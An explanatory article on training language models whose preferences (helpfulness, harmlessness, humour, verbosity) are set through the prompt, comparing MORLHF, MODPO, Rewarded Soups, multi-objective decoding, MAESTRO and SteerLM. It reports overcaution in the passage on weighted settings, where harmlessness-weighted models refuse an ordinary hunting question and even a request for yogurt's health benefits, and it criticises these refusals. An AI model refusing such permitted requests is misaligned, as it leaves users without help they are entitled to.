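# Steering one language model to different preferences through its prompt

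## What does it mean to set a model's preferences through its prompt?

Preference conditioning trains a language model so that a short piece of text in its prompt determines which qualities its answers favour. The same model can then give one person a cautious answer and another a detailed, less guarded answer to the same question. The technique grew out of the standard methods for turning language models into useful assistants. It is needed because those methods normally leave a model with one fixed set of priorities.

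### How training gives a model its preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities together determine the probability of any complete answer. Researchers therefore treat the model as a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy gives each possible answer y to a request x a probability, written π(y | x). The model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts to shape those probabilities.

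After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the base model Llama 3.1 405B continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) fixes much of this. Developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar answers.

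Somebody has to supply those good answers, though, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The next stage uses such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives an answer a score, r(x, y), and stands in for the human raters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

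exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. When one response scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the raters' recorded choices as well as possible.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards whatever scored well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this process turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed written instructions more reliably. The algorithm tries to maximise

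average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers and is accurate only for text that resembles them. Without it the policy can wander off into text that scores well for bad reasons, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

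*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the best policy for the formula above is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Solving this for the reward gives β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels when two answers to the same request are compared. A developer can therefore drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, with the largest corrections where the policy currently ranks a pair incorrectly. Lambert places both methods in a longer sequence of training stages, which now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

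### Why one reward means one trade-off

Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a thorough answer to a delicate question and 40 prefer a guarded one. A reward model that fits these votes gives the thorough answer a lead of about 0.4 points, the lead at which the Bradley–Terry formula yields 60%. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.2, the best policy writes the thorough answer about 88% of the time. Everyone, including the 40% who prefer the guarded answer, gets that answer only about 12% of the time, because the formula for the best policy doesn't depend on who is asking. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize the standard procedure for committing to a "single, developer-chosen average preference".

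A developer can make the trade-off explicit by training a separate reward model for each *objective*, a quality that an answer can have more or less of, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. The total reward is a weighted sum of these models' scores. The *preference weights*, non-negative numbers that add up to 1, set how much each objective counts. But the weights are fixed once training ends. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditioned Language Policy* that developers often need several expensive runs to find good weights, and that changing the weights or β afterwards requires another run.

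This matters mainly because the objectives often conflict. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, took pairs of answers from a model after SFT and checked how often a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked the two answers in the same order. The reward models agreed on about 26% of pairs, whereas two unrelated scorers would agree on half.

### A policy with the preference as an input

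A *preference-conditioned policy* takes one more input than an ordinary policy: the *setting* s, which is the part of the prompt that describes the wanted preferences. It answers request x with y with probability π(y | x, s). During training, the setting varies from example to example, and what counts as a good answer varies with it. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but anyone who can edit the prompt can change s.

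Settings come in three kinds.

- A **target score** names the level that an answer should reach on an objective, such as helpfulness 5 out of 5. It usually sits in a *tag*, a short string in a fixed format.
- **Preference weights** state relative importance. Lee and colleagues write them as a plain sentence, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", while He and colleagues put a marker for each reward in front of the request, followed by its number.
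- **Ordinary words** describe the preference as one would to a colleague: keep it short, and warn me if any of this is illegal. Such text often goes into the *system prompt*, which stands before the user's message and sets how the model should behave.

Weights, target scores and ordinary words make different requests, even when they sound alike. Weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness make one point of harmlessness count as much as four points of helpfulness, on whatever scales the two reward models use. A pair of target scores specifies the result instead, which may be impossible to achieve, such as top marks on two objectives that conflict. Ordinary words specify neither a trade-off nor a result, so the model has to infer, for example, how much brevity the user would give up for a warning.

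Lee and colleagues give an example from a model they trained with MAESTRO, their method for teaching a model to follow weights. The user asked, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed game including deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, moose and bear, and called hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. At equal weights, it gave a similar list, then told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

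The middle answer is probably the one most people would want. The last is hard to defend as judgement, since hunting is legal in many places and the question is ordinary, and it makes sense only as a way to score. When helpfulness has no weight, an empty reply loses no points, and a refusal is about as harmless as text can be. The setting changes how replies score on particular reward models, and those scores can be wrong. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, models that Lee and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, refused even to list the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second one, not used in training, gave them low scores.

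### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

To judge a preference-conditioned policy, researchers run it at many settings and plot its average score on each objective. Take four settings, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

| Result | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

B beats D on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, every gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. These three form the *Pareto front*, the set of results where no objective can improve without another getting worse. They are the front only among these four results; a better model might beat all of them.

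*Hypervolume* summarizes a front as one number. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point to each point on the front, counting overlaps once. The reference point, here (0, 0), is worse than every result. For A, B and C the area is 11. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. Without B, which is a good compromise between the objectives, the area falls to 7.

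Hypervolume depends on the reference point and on the scales of the reward models, so values from different papers are rarely comparable. Lee and colleagues place their reference point slightly below the worst scores in their own comparison. Hypervolume can also be high for a model that hardly responds to its setting. Three results at (3.1, 2.9), (3, 3) and (2.9, 3.1) still cover an area of about 9.6, though a user who moved the setting from one end to the other would barely notice a difference. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish pushing the front outwards, which means better answers at every trade-off, from stretching it, which means a wider choice of trade-offs. Stretching the front is part of *steerability*, which is how far and how evenly the results move when the setting changes.

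Hypervolume also ignores which setting produced which point. If a model gave its most harmless answers to users who asked for helpfulness, and its most helpful answers to users who asked for harmlessness, its area would still be 11. Lee and colleagues also report an average that detects this mismatch by weighting each result by the preferences in its prompt. If A is the result for a prompt asking for pure helpfulness, B for an even split and C for pure harmlessness, the average is about 3.7. Swapping A and C lowers it to about 1.7.

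### Neighbouring techniques

Anyone can type "be 80% harmless" into a chatbot whose developers never trained it on such settings. Lee and colleagues tested what the training adds. They took a model trained to trade harmlessness against helpfulness, changed its prompt to humour and helpfulness, did the reverse, and compared both with a model that had only been through SFT. The prompts barely changed the SFT model's results, while the conditioned models' results spanned a range four to five times as wide. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants. The boundary between preference conditioning and ordinary prompting is also blurry, since instruction training like InstructGPT's already teaches a model to respond to many requests about style and content. Preference conditioning differs in that its training rewards or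 demonstrates the right response to each setting.

"Steering" can also mean changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while it writes, for example by adding a vector associated with politeness. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which such vectors did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. Activation editing also requires access to the model's internals while it runs, whereas preference conditioning needs only the prompt.

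*Parameter merging* also leaves the prompt unchanged. A developer trains one model for each objective, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the preference weights, which produces a new model for each trade-off.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were putting preferences into a model's input before chat assistants existed. Lee and colleagues trace the practice in reinforcement learning to at least 2011, when work on problems with several objectives fed a single learned function the weight on each objective along with the state of the environment. Some researchers still train a population of policies instead, arguing that one policy conditioned on the weights performs poorly as the number of objectives grows.

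For text, the best-known early example is CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters from Salesforce. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text, with a *control code* in front of each passage that gave its source or type. The model learned the probability of a text given its code. Starting from the words "A knife", the code for horror produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the code for reviews produced a review from a satisfied customer. Product reviews also carried their star rating. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. The rating is in effect a target score, although CTRL's codes only described text that people had already written, and its training used no reward model to judge which texts were better.

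*Loss-conditional training* is a closer parallel to preference weights. A loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and it is often a weighted sum. In image compression, one term penalises distortion and another penalises file size, and researchers usually trained a separate network for each balance between them. *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* (Dosovitskiy, 2020) explains the alternative. For each training example, the procedure draws the weights at random, uses them to compute the loss, and feeds them to the network as an input. To do well on average, the network has to adjust its output to the weights. *You Only Train Once* (Dosovitskiy and Djolonga) demonstrated this on image compression, artistic style transfer and a type of generative image model. Lee and colleagues do something close to this, with reward models in place of the loss terms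 and a sentence in the prompt in place of the input vector.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the kind of model that writes text to reinforcement learning and gave it a target score. The training data were recordings of play in video games and simulated robot tasks, with each step labelled with the total reward still to come in that recording. The model learned to predict the next action from this number and the recent history. The user enters the total they want and, after each action, subtracts the reward just earned. On every task tested, the totals the model achieved rose and fell closely with the totals requested, and in the game Pong they matched almost exactly. A version of the model trained only on random walks through a small graph could find shortest paths.

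The central limit of imitating labelled recordings, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is "trajectory stitching", the difficulty of joining the good parts of several mediocre attempts into one good attempt. A chat answer is simpler in one respect, since it normally gets a single score at the end and the target never needs updating along the way. By 2023 researchers had also applied the idea to the first stage of language-model training. Castillo and colleagues describe experiments from that year in which researchers marked segments of the training text as good or bad, and found that a model conditioned on the good label produced less undesirable text while keeping its performance on other tasks.

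## Why train one model instead of many?

The usual argument for preference conditioning is that it costs less than training many models. A developer who trains a separate policy for every trade-off pays for each one, and the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly. The argument is sound, but the saving depends on how many trade-offs people actually need, and some expenses are the same for both methods.

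### Counting the policies

Preference weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so the count depends on a step size. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, round weights to one decimal place. Choosing weights then means sharing out ten units of 0.1 among the objectives. Draw the ten units as dots in a row, with a divider wherever one objective's share ends and the next begins. Three objectives need two dividers, which makes 12 positions in all, and there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ways to place the dividers. In general, n objectives with steps of 1/k allow

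(k + n − 1)! / (k! · (n − 1)!)

sets of weights. With steps of 0.1 that is 11 for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the last figure to 10,626. Gupta and colleagues call the growth exponential. With a fixed step it is slower than that, though this is little comfort at ten objectives, where the count is 92,378.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, argue that so fine a grid is necessary, citing older work in which small changes to the weights produced large changes in the result. But Lee and colleagues point to a 1997 finding that evenly spaced weights give very unevenly spaced results, so some of the 66 policies would be near-duplicates while gaps remained elsewhere. In practice, researchers train far fewer. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained separate policies at five sets of weights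 for two objectives. For three objectives they trained just one, at equal weights, because of the expense. The figure of 1,001 is best read as the number of policies needed for complete coverage, which is more than any developer would train.

### What the alternatives train, store and run

**MORLHF**, or multi-objective RLHF, is the direct approach. For each set of weights, the developer runs ordinary RLHF with the weighted sum of scores as the reward, which produces a policy for that trade-off. The developer stores all the policies and gives each user the one trained with the weights closest to their preferences. Answering takes no more compute than with a single model.

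**MODPO** replaces the reinforcement learning with a version of DPO. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from pairs of answers that raters compared on one objective, and bring in the other objectives through reward models. Take pairs compared on helpfulness, with weight w₁, and a harmlessness reward model, with weight w₂. For a pair A and B, let D be how much more training has raised the log-probability of A than that of B, and let M be A's harmlessness score minus B's. Training adjusts the policy until

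σ((β · D − w₂ · M) / w₁)

matches the chance that a rater finds A more helpful. Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a difference in scores.

Suppose, for example, that A is one point more helpful than B but two points less harmless, and the weights are equal. A's weighted total is then half a point lower, so the policy ought to lean towards B, even though helpfulness raters choose A 73% of the time. At β · D = −0.5, the bracket equals (−0.5 + 1) / 0.5 = 1, and σ(1) is 73%. The policy therefore fits the raters' choices on helpfulness while favouring B, the better answer overall. Plain DPO, which lacks the extra term, would have pushed the policy towards A on the same pairs.

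With MODPO, the developer trains the extra reward models once and reuses them for every set of weights. But the weights are part of the training formula, so each set still needs its own policy. On a safety task, Zhou and colleagues measured 4.0 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) per policy for MODPO and 13.8 for MORLHF. On answering questions at length, MODPO took 9.4 and MORLHF took 34.0. MORLHF therefore used about three and a half times as many GPU hours per policy on both tasks.

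**Rewarded Soups** reduces the number of training runs by merging model parameters. It starts every policy from the same model and trains one per objective, so five objectives need five training runs instead of 1,001. If two objectives have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, each parameter in the merged model is 0.3 times its value in the first policy plus 0.7 times its value in the second. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, but each new set of objective weights needs a new merge. Rame and colleagues expect merging to produce a good model only when the policies share a starting point and haven't moved far from it.

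**Multi-objective decoding** trains the same policies but combines their predictions instead of their parameters. The method, introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), runs every policy at each step. It raises each policy's probability for a candidate token to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the highest product. Suppose the helpful policy gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 20%, while the harmless policy gives them 10% and 70%. At equal weights, the products are about 0.24 and 0.37, so the answer opens with "Sorry". With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, they are about 0.42 and 0.26, so it opens with "Sure".

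The rule has a good mathematical pedigree. By the formula that DPO starts from, the best policy for objective i is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ / β). Raise each of these policies to the power of its weight, multiply them together, and the result is proportional to

π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β),

because the weights sum to 1. This is exactly the policy that MORLHF would be looking for at those weights. The equality holds for whole answers and perfectly trained policies; picking one token at a time is an approximation. The price comes when the model answers, since five objectives mean five models in memory and five computations for every token. The policies can differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

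| Approach | Policies for 2, 3 and 5 objectives | Policies run per token |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11, 66 and 1,001 | 1 |
| MODPO | 11, 66 and 1,001 | 1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2, 3 and 5 | 1, after merging |
| Multi-objective decoding | 2, 3 and 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Preference-conditioned policy | 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |

The counts for MORLHF and MODPO assume steps of 0.1. The other approaches accept any weights.

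### What researchers measured

Two comparisons, made two years apart, measured training time in hours. Both used Llama 2 7B, trained to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness. Yang and colleagues tested their own single-model method, Rewards-in-Context, which fine-tunes a model on answers labelled with their reward scores. Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO, which uses reinforcement learning.

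| Method | GPU hours, Yang and colleagues | GPU hours, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 1,477.1 (5 policies) | 101.94 (11 policies) |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 (2 policies) | 18.53 (2 policies) |
| Rewards-in-Context | 153.2 | 20.12 |
| MAESTRO | – | 8.95 |

The 153.2 hours include two online rounds, in which the model generates new answers and trains on the better ones. The total was 103.6 hours with one round and 54.0 hours with none.

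In the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, training a single model took about a tenth as many hours as MORLHF. The absolute hours are not comparable across papers, because the hardware and datasets differ. Yang and colleagues used V100 processors with 32 GB of memory and the HH-RLHF dataset, which has about 160,000 prompts. A single reinforcement learning run in their study works out at roughly 285 hours. Lee and colleagues used the newer A100 with 80 GB and the BeaverTails dataset, which has 30,000 prompts, and a run works out at roughly 9.3 hours. Shi and colleagues, training the same 7B model on a third kind of processor, report three workers running for 18 hours.

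The 285-hour figure comes from two rows of the table. MORLHF trained three more policies than Rewarded Soups and took 854.4 hours longer, or about 285 hours per policy. Subtracting two such runs from the Rewarded Soups total leaves about 53 hours, close to the 54.0 hours for the purely supervised stage of Rewards-in-Context. The older totals therefore seem to include one shared round of SFT, which prepares the starting model. The same calculation on the newer totals leaves no remainder, so they seem to omit SFT.

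This matters because the two studies disagree about Rewards-in-Context, which took a quarter as long as Rewarded Soups in the first and 9% longer in the second. Omitting SFT probably explains some of the reversal, since the supervised stage is part of Rewards-in-Context but only preparation for the other methods. If SFT took about a third as long as Rewards-in-Context, as it did in the older study, adding it would bring Rewarded Soups to about 26 hours and MAESTRO to about 16, and Rewards-in-Context would again take less time than Rewarded Soups. Dataset size probably matters too. Reinforcement learning went through all the prompts once in both studies, so it took much less time with the smaller dataset, while the supervised stage of Rewards-in-Context ran for 20,000 steps in both.

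MAESTRO took 8.95 hours, slightly less than one MORLHF run in the same study. It changes the weights from prompt to prompt within a single run, instead of from one run to the next, and this adds almost no time.

The reported savings depend mostly on how many separate policies the researchers chose to count. If Yang and colleagues had trained eleven policies instead of five, MORLHF would have taken about 3,190 hours, and their method would have needed 5% as many hours instead of 10%. If Lee and colleagues had stopped at five, MAESTRO's share would have risen from 9% to 19%. On Lee and colleagues' hardware, MORLHF would need about 610 hours to train 66 policies, enough to cover three objectives in steps of 0.1, but only 18.5 hours to train two, which is less than Rewards-in-Context needs. A developer who wants only one cautious model and one frank model can therefore reasonably train them separately.

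GPU hours also don't measure waiting time. Rame and colleagues stress that separate policies can train in parallel on machines that never communicate. With enough processors, eleven runs take no longer than one.

### What one model does not save

Training a single policy still requires judging its answers on every objective. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes how this is typically done, with one reward model per objective, trained on pairs of answers that have a separate preference label for each objective. Such data are scarce. Gupta and colleagues note that preference datasets for different objectives usually cover different answers, and that labelling the same answers on every objective is laborious and probably expensive, even when an AI system does it. They therefore criticise controllable preference optimization, another single-model method, for needing labels on all objectives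 for every answer it trains on.

A developer can avoid the problem by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each on its own dataset, then having both score any answer. MAESTRO, Rewards-in-Context and the method of Gupta and colleagues get their scores this way. Someone still has to build the reward models, but the table above leaves out that work because both groups used ready-made models from public collections. A company with its own objective, such as following its house style, would have to collect the comparisons itself.

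Adding an objective later is harder with one model. With Rewarded Soups, the developer trains one more policy and includes it in the average. A conditioned policy generally needs further training with the new objective in its prompts, although MAESTRO's partial success on a pair of objectives it hadn't trained on suggests that some of the skill carries over. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* that this need for retraining is a reason to leave the language model unchanged. In their method, reward models that can score unfinished answers adjust the model's probabilities as it writes. This avoids all policy training but requires a specialised reward model for each objective and a fresh calculation at every token.

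The storage argument has also weakened. All the methods in both comparisons used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains a small set of add-on parameters, called an adapter. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. With the thickness of 64 that both groups used, the thin matrices hold about 524,000 numbers, 3% of the original. Sixty-six adapters take up only about twice the space of the model itself, and 1,001 would take up the space of about thirty models, which is still a modest amount of disk space. LoRA also reduces the memory needed for multi-objective decoding, since Shi and colleagues can keep one copy of the large model in memory with an adapter for each objective. But each adapter still needs its own training run, and decoding still needs a computation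 per objective for every token.

Training one steerable model also helps a developer who will ship only a single trade-off. The developer can try fifty settings in an afternoon by editing the prompt and pick one after reading the answers, instead of repeating training runs to find good weights for the objectives. Merging models gives the same freedom but requires one training run per objective.

### Serving many users at once

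The case for one model is stronger once people start using it. A processor handles requests most efficiently in batches, because it can load a set of parameters once and apply them to many users' text. If the preference is in the prompt, a request for 80% harmlessness can share a batch with a request for 20%, because both use the same parameters. The only extra work is reading a slightly longer prompt.

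Merged models lose this advantage when every user has different weights. Each new combination needs its own average of the parameters, and requests that use different averages can't simply share one loaded model. Gupta and colleagues argue that merging for each request takes a lot of computation as the number of objectives grows and the weights become finer, even with LoRA. They give no timings, so the amount of extra computation is uncertain, and it also depends on the product. A service with five fixed presets could merge five models in advance and send each user to the right one, but a service that gives every user a slider for each objective would have to keep merging new models.

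## How does a model learn to hit a score written in its prompt?

Target scores are the simplest kind of setting to train. The developer collects recorded answers, scores each one on every objective, writes its scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answer. Good and bad answers both stay in the data, labeled with their scores. After training, a user types the scores they want, and the model writes the kind of answer that had those scores in the training data.

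### What the labels teach

SFT pulls a model towards the distribution of its training data. With labelled data, this is the distribution of recorded answers y to a request x that carried the scores s. Bayes' rule splits it into three parts:

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x) · P(s | x, y) / P(s | x).

P(y | x) is the share of answers to x in the data that are y. P(s | x, y) is the chance that the answer y to x has the label s, and P(s | x) is the share of all answers to x that have that label.

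Suppose the training data contains 100 answers to a question about mending a puncture: 60 brief, 30 fuller, and 10 that explain every step. Raters gave a 9 to three of the brief answers, six of the fuller ones and six of the detailed ones. Given "helpfulness 9" in its prompt, a model that has learned this distribution writes a brief answer 20% of the time, a fuller one 40% and a detailed one 40%. The share of detailed answers rises from 10% to 40% because the model now imitates only the answers that scored 9.

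RLHF can also favour kinds of answer that aren't in the data, whereas training on labelled scores only selects from those that are. If none of the 100 answers had scored 9, P(s = 9 | x) would be zero, the formula would be undefined, and anything the model wrote when prompted for a 9 would be extrapolation.

Real datasets often hold only two to four answers to each request, so almost every request has no example answer for some scores. If a request has no answer scoring 9, the model has to learn what such answers have in common from other requests and apply it here. It has thousands of examples to learn from for a common score, but very few for a rare score or a rare combination of scores.

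### Which scores are within reach

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this kind of training under several names. *RvS* (2021) puts many of the methods into one framework, in which a policy learns from recordings labelled with their outcome, either a goal reached or a reward earned. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) then worked out what the reward version can guarantee, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* With unlimited data, they proved, the policy's average result falls short of the requested total by at most

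ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual effect, and α is the smallest share of recordings from any one starting point that earned the requested total. The proof also assumes that the target goes down as rewards come in, as in Decision Transformer.

Chat is an easy case for this theorem. One can treat the whole answer as a single step, and a fixed reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so ε and the bound are both zero. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy hits any score that the data contains.

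Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove another bound for limited data. For single-step answers to the same mix of requests, it reduces to √(2L) / α, where L is the model's average error on the training distribution and α is the fraction of recorded answers that have the requested score. If L is 0.0002 and a tenth of recorded answers have the score, the model may lose up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one in a hundred has it, the bound is 2, which exceeds the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. Real models often do better than this worst case, but the bound shows why a low average error is weak evidence that a model can hit rare scores.

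Combinations of scores quickly become rare as objectives are added. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the same Bayes formula for a list of scores instead of one, so α becomes the share of answers that match the whole list. If a tenth of answers had the top score on each of five unrelated objectives, only one answer in 100,000 would have all five top scores, and even fewer would if the objectives conflicted.

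Noisy scores cause a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.9. Another gives 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A policy asked for 1 always chooses the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, and it earns 0.1 on average. The same could happen with human ratings. One answer might reliably get an 8, while another gets a 9 from one rater in ten and a 2 from the rest. A model trained on the raw ratings and asked for a 9 will then write the divisive answer.

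Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested how well the policy performs when good recordings are scarce. They recorded a point wandering at random across a plane, drifting away from a goal region in the middle. In one version, the reward was 1 per step in the goal and -1 per step in a ring around it, so hardly any recorded walks finished with a positive total. The policies trained on scores couldn't reach a positive total either. In another version, the reward decreased gradually with distance from the goal, and the same methods did well because mediocre walks now gave information about where the goal was.

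A developer could instead discard all but the best answers and train the model to imitate those. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that this has similar guarantees to training on all the answers with their scores when the aim is simply a high score. Keeping the low-scoring answers helps if the model can still learn something useful from them, and it also lets the user choose which score to ask for.

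### SteerLM

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the chip company Nvidia applied the idea to a chat assistant. They started from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had rated answers on 13 attributes. They kept seven attributes and rescaled the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Each answer's label is a single line of text listing each attribute and its number. One example starts with "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9" and continues with creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness.

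The method has four steps.

1. Train an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a request and an answer and writes the attribute string.
2. Use the predictor to label the training data. This replaces the volunteers' ratings on 48,800 Open Assistant conversations and adds labels to 348,600 from HH-RLHF, which has no attribute ratings.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model to write each answer from the request and its string.
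4. Ask the resulting model for answers with quality 9, label what it writes with the predictor, and fine-tune it again on those answers and labels.

Dong and colleagues replace human ratings with a model's predictions. They argue that volunteers misread instructions and differ in strictness, and that a predictor evens out these errors and differences. The gambling example suggests a further benefit. The predictor outputs the label to which it assigns the highest probability, so an answer that one rater in ten loves gets the low score that most raters would give it.

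For their main test, Dong and colleagues used a model with 43 billion parameters and the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark. They set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5. SteerLM totalled 655.75 and ChatGPT 629.25, a lead of about a third of a point per question. Length may explain part of the lead, because SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters against ChatGPT's 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Twelve volunteers who ranked the answers without knowing their source also preferred SteerLM. Its lead was 59 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning roughly 59% of comparisons, but the margins of error overlap widely.

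An ablation, which adds the ingredients one at a time, shows where the result came from.

| Training | Score as % of ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| All of Open Assistant, no labels | 79.7 |
| + human attribute labels | 96.2 |
| + extra training on the 3,400 best answers | 98.1 |
| + labels from the predictor | 102.7 |
| + HH-RLHF and a small dataset about the model's identity | 103.7 |
| + the model's own answers (step 4) | 104.2 |

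The labels account for most of the gain, but the baseline is unusually weak because it imitates every answer in the collection, including the bad ones, with no way to tell them apart. Few developers would train a model that way. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the top-rated answers from the same collection, scored 102.4%. Some of that score may come from Guanaco having more parameters than SteerLM, but the result fits the theory's finding that filtering and labelling perform similarly when the only goal is a good answer.

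The case for labels therefore depends on whether users can steer the model by changing them, which the benchmark doesn't test because it uses one setting throughout. Dong and colleagues tested this separately for toxicity, using 100 conversation openings from a dataset of attempts to provoke bad answers. They raised the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 and scored the responses with Perspective, a standard toxicity classifier whose scale runs from 0 to 1.

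| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Answers get more toxic as the requested toxicity rises, but those at the highest setting are only slightly more toxic than those at the lowest. A likely reason is that a collection of conversations with a helpful assistant probably contains few very toxic answers. Humour changed abruptly rather than gradually. When asked for a joke with humour set to 9, the model told one, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any.

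Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) followed up with *HelpSteer*, a dataset of about 37,000 answers that paid annotators rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They dropped step 4, which had added little, and replaced the predictor with a model that outputs numbers directly. Llama 2 70B trained with the labels scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Trained on the same conversations without labels, it scored 6.29.

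Control was uneven again. Turning up verbosity raised the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades. The way complexity was measured might explain the difference. Annotators judged whether an answer needed expert knowledge, while the reading-level formula uses only the length of words and sentences. A short explanation of gravity as the curvature of spacetime can therefore be hard to understand and still score as easy reading. The data doesn't obviously explain the difference, because annotators' ratings varied almost as much for complexity as for verbosity.

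### SteerLM 2.0 and missed targets

The original training does not penalize the model for missing a target. Suppose that in step 4 the model gets a request for quality 9 and writes an answer of quality 5. The predictor labels it 5, and the model trains on it as a correct example of quality 5, so the model never learns that the answer was a bad response to the request for 9.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a correction, SteerLM 2.0, in *HelpSteer2*. They use Bayes' rule in the other direction. If a reward model can say how likely an answer is to deserve the attributes a, then the ideal policy is

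P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where P(y | x) comes from an ordinary model trained without labels. The original method hopes to learn the left side from examples. SteerLM 2.0 computes the right side for actual answers and trains the model to match it.

Suppose the setting is helpfulness 4, the top of the scale, and there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Ordinary model | Chance of deserving a 4 | Product | Ideal share | Current model |
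|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.05 | 15% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 36% | 35% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 48% | 25% |

Training makes C more likely and A less likely, and leaves B about as likely as before. Unlike the first version, it lowers the probability of answers that miss the target when the prompt sets that target. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method samples ten for each of 20,000 requests from the original SteerLM model and corrects for how likely that model was to produce each one. The full procedure consists of two such rounds.

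A reward model normally outputs a single number, such as 3.2, but the formula requires the probability of each score. Wang and colleagues turn the number into a bell-like curve over the scale and choose its width to match the spread in the training data.

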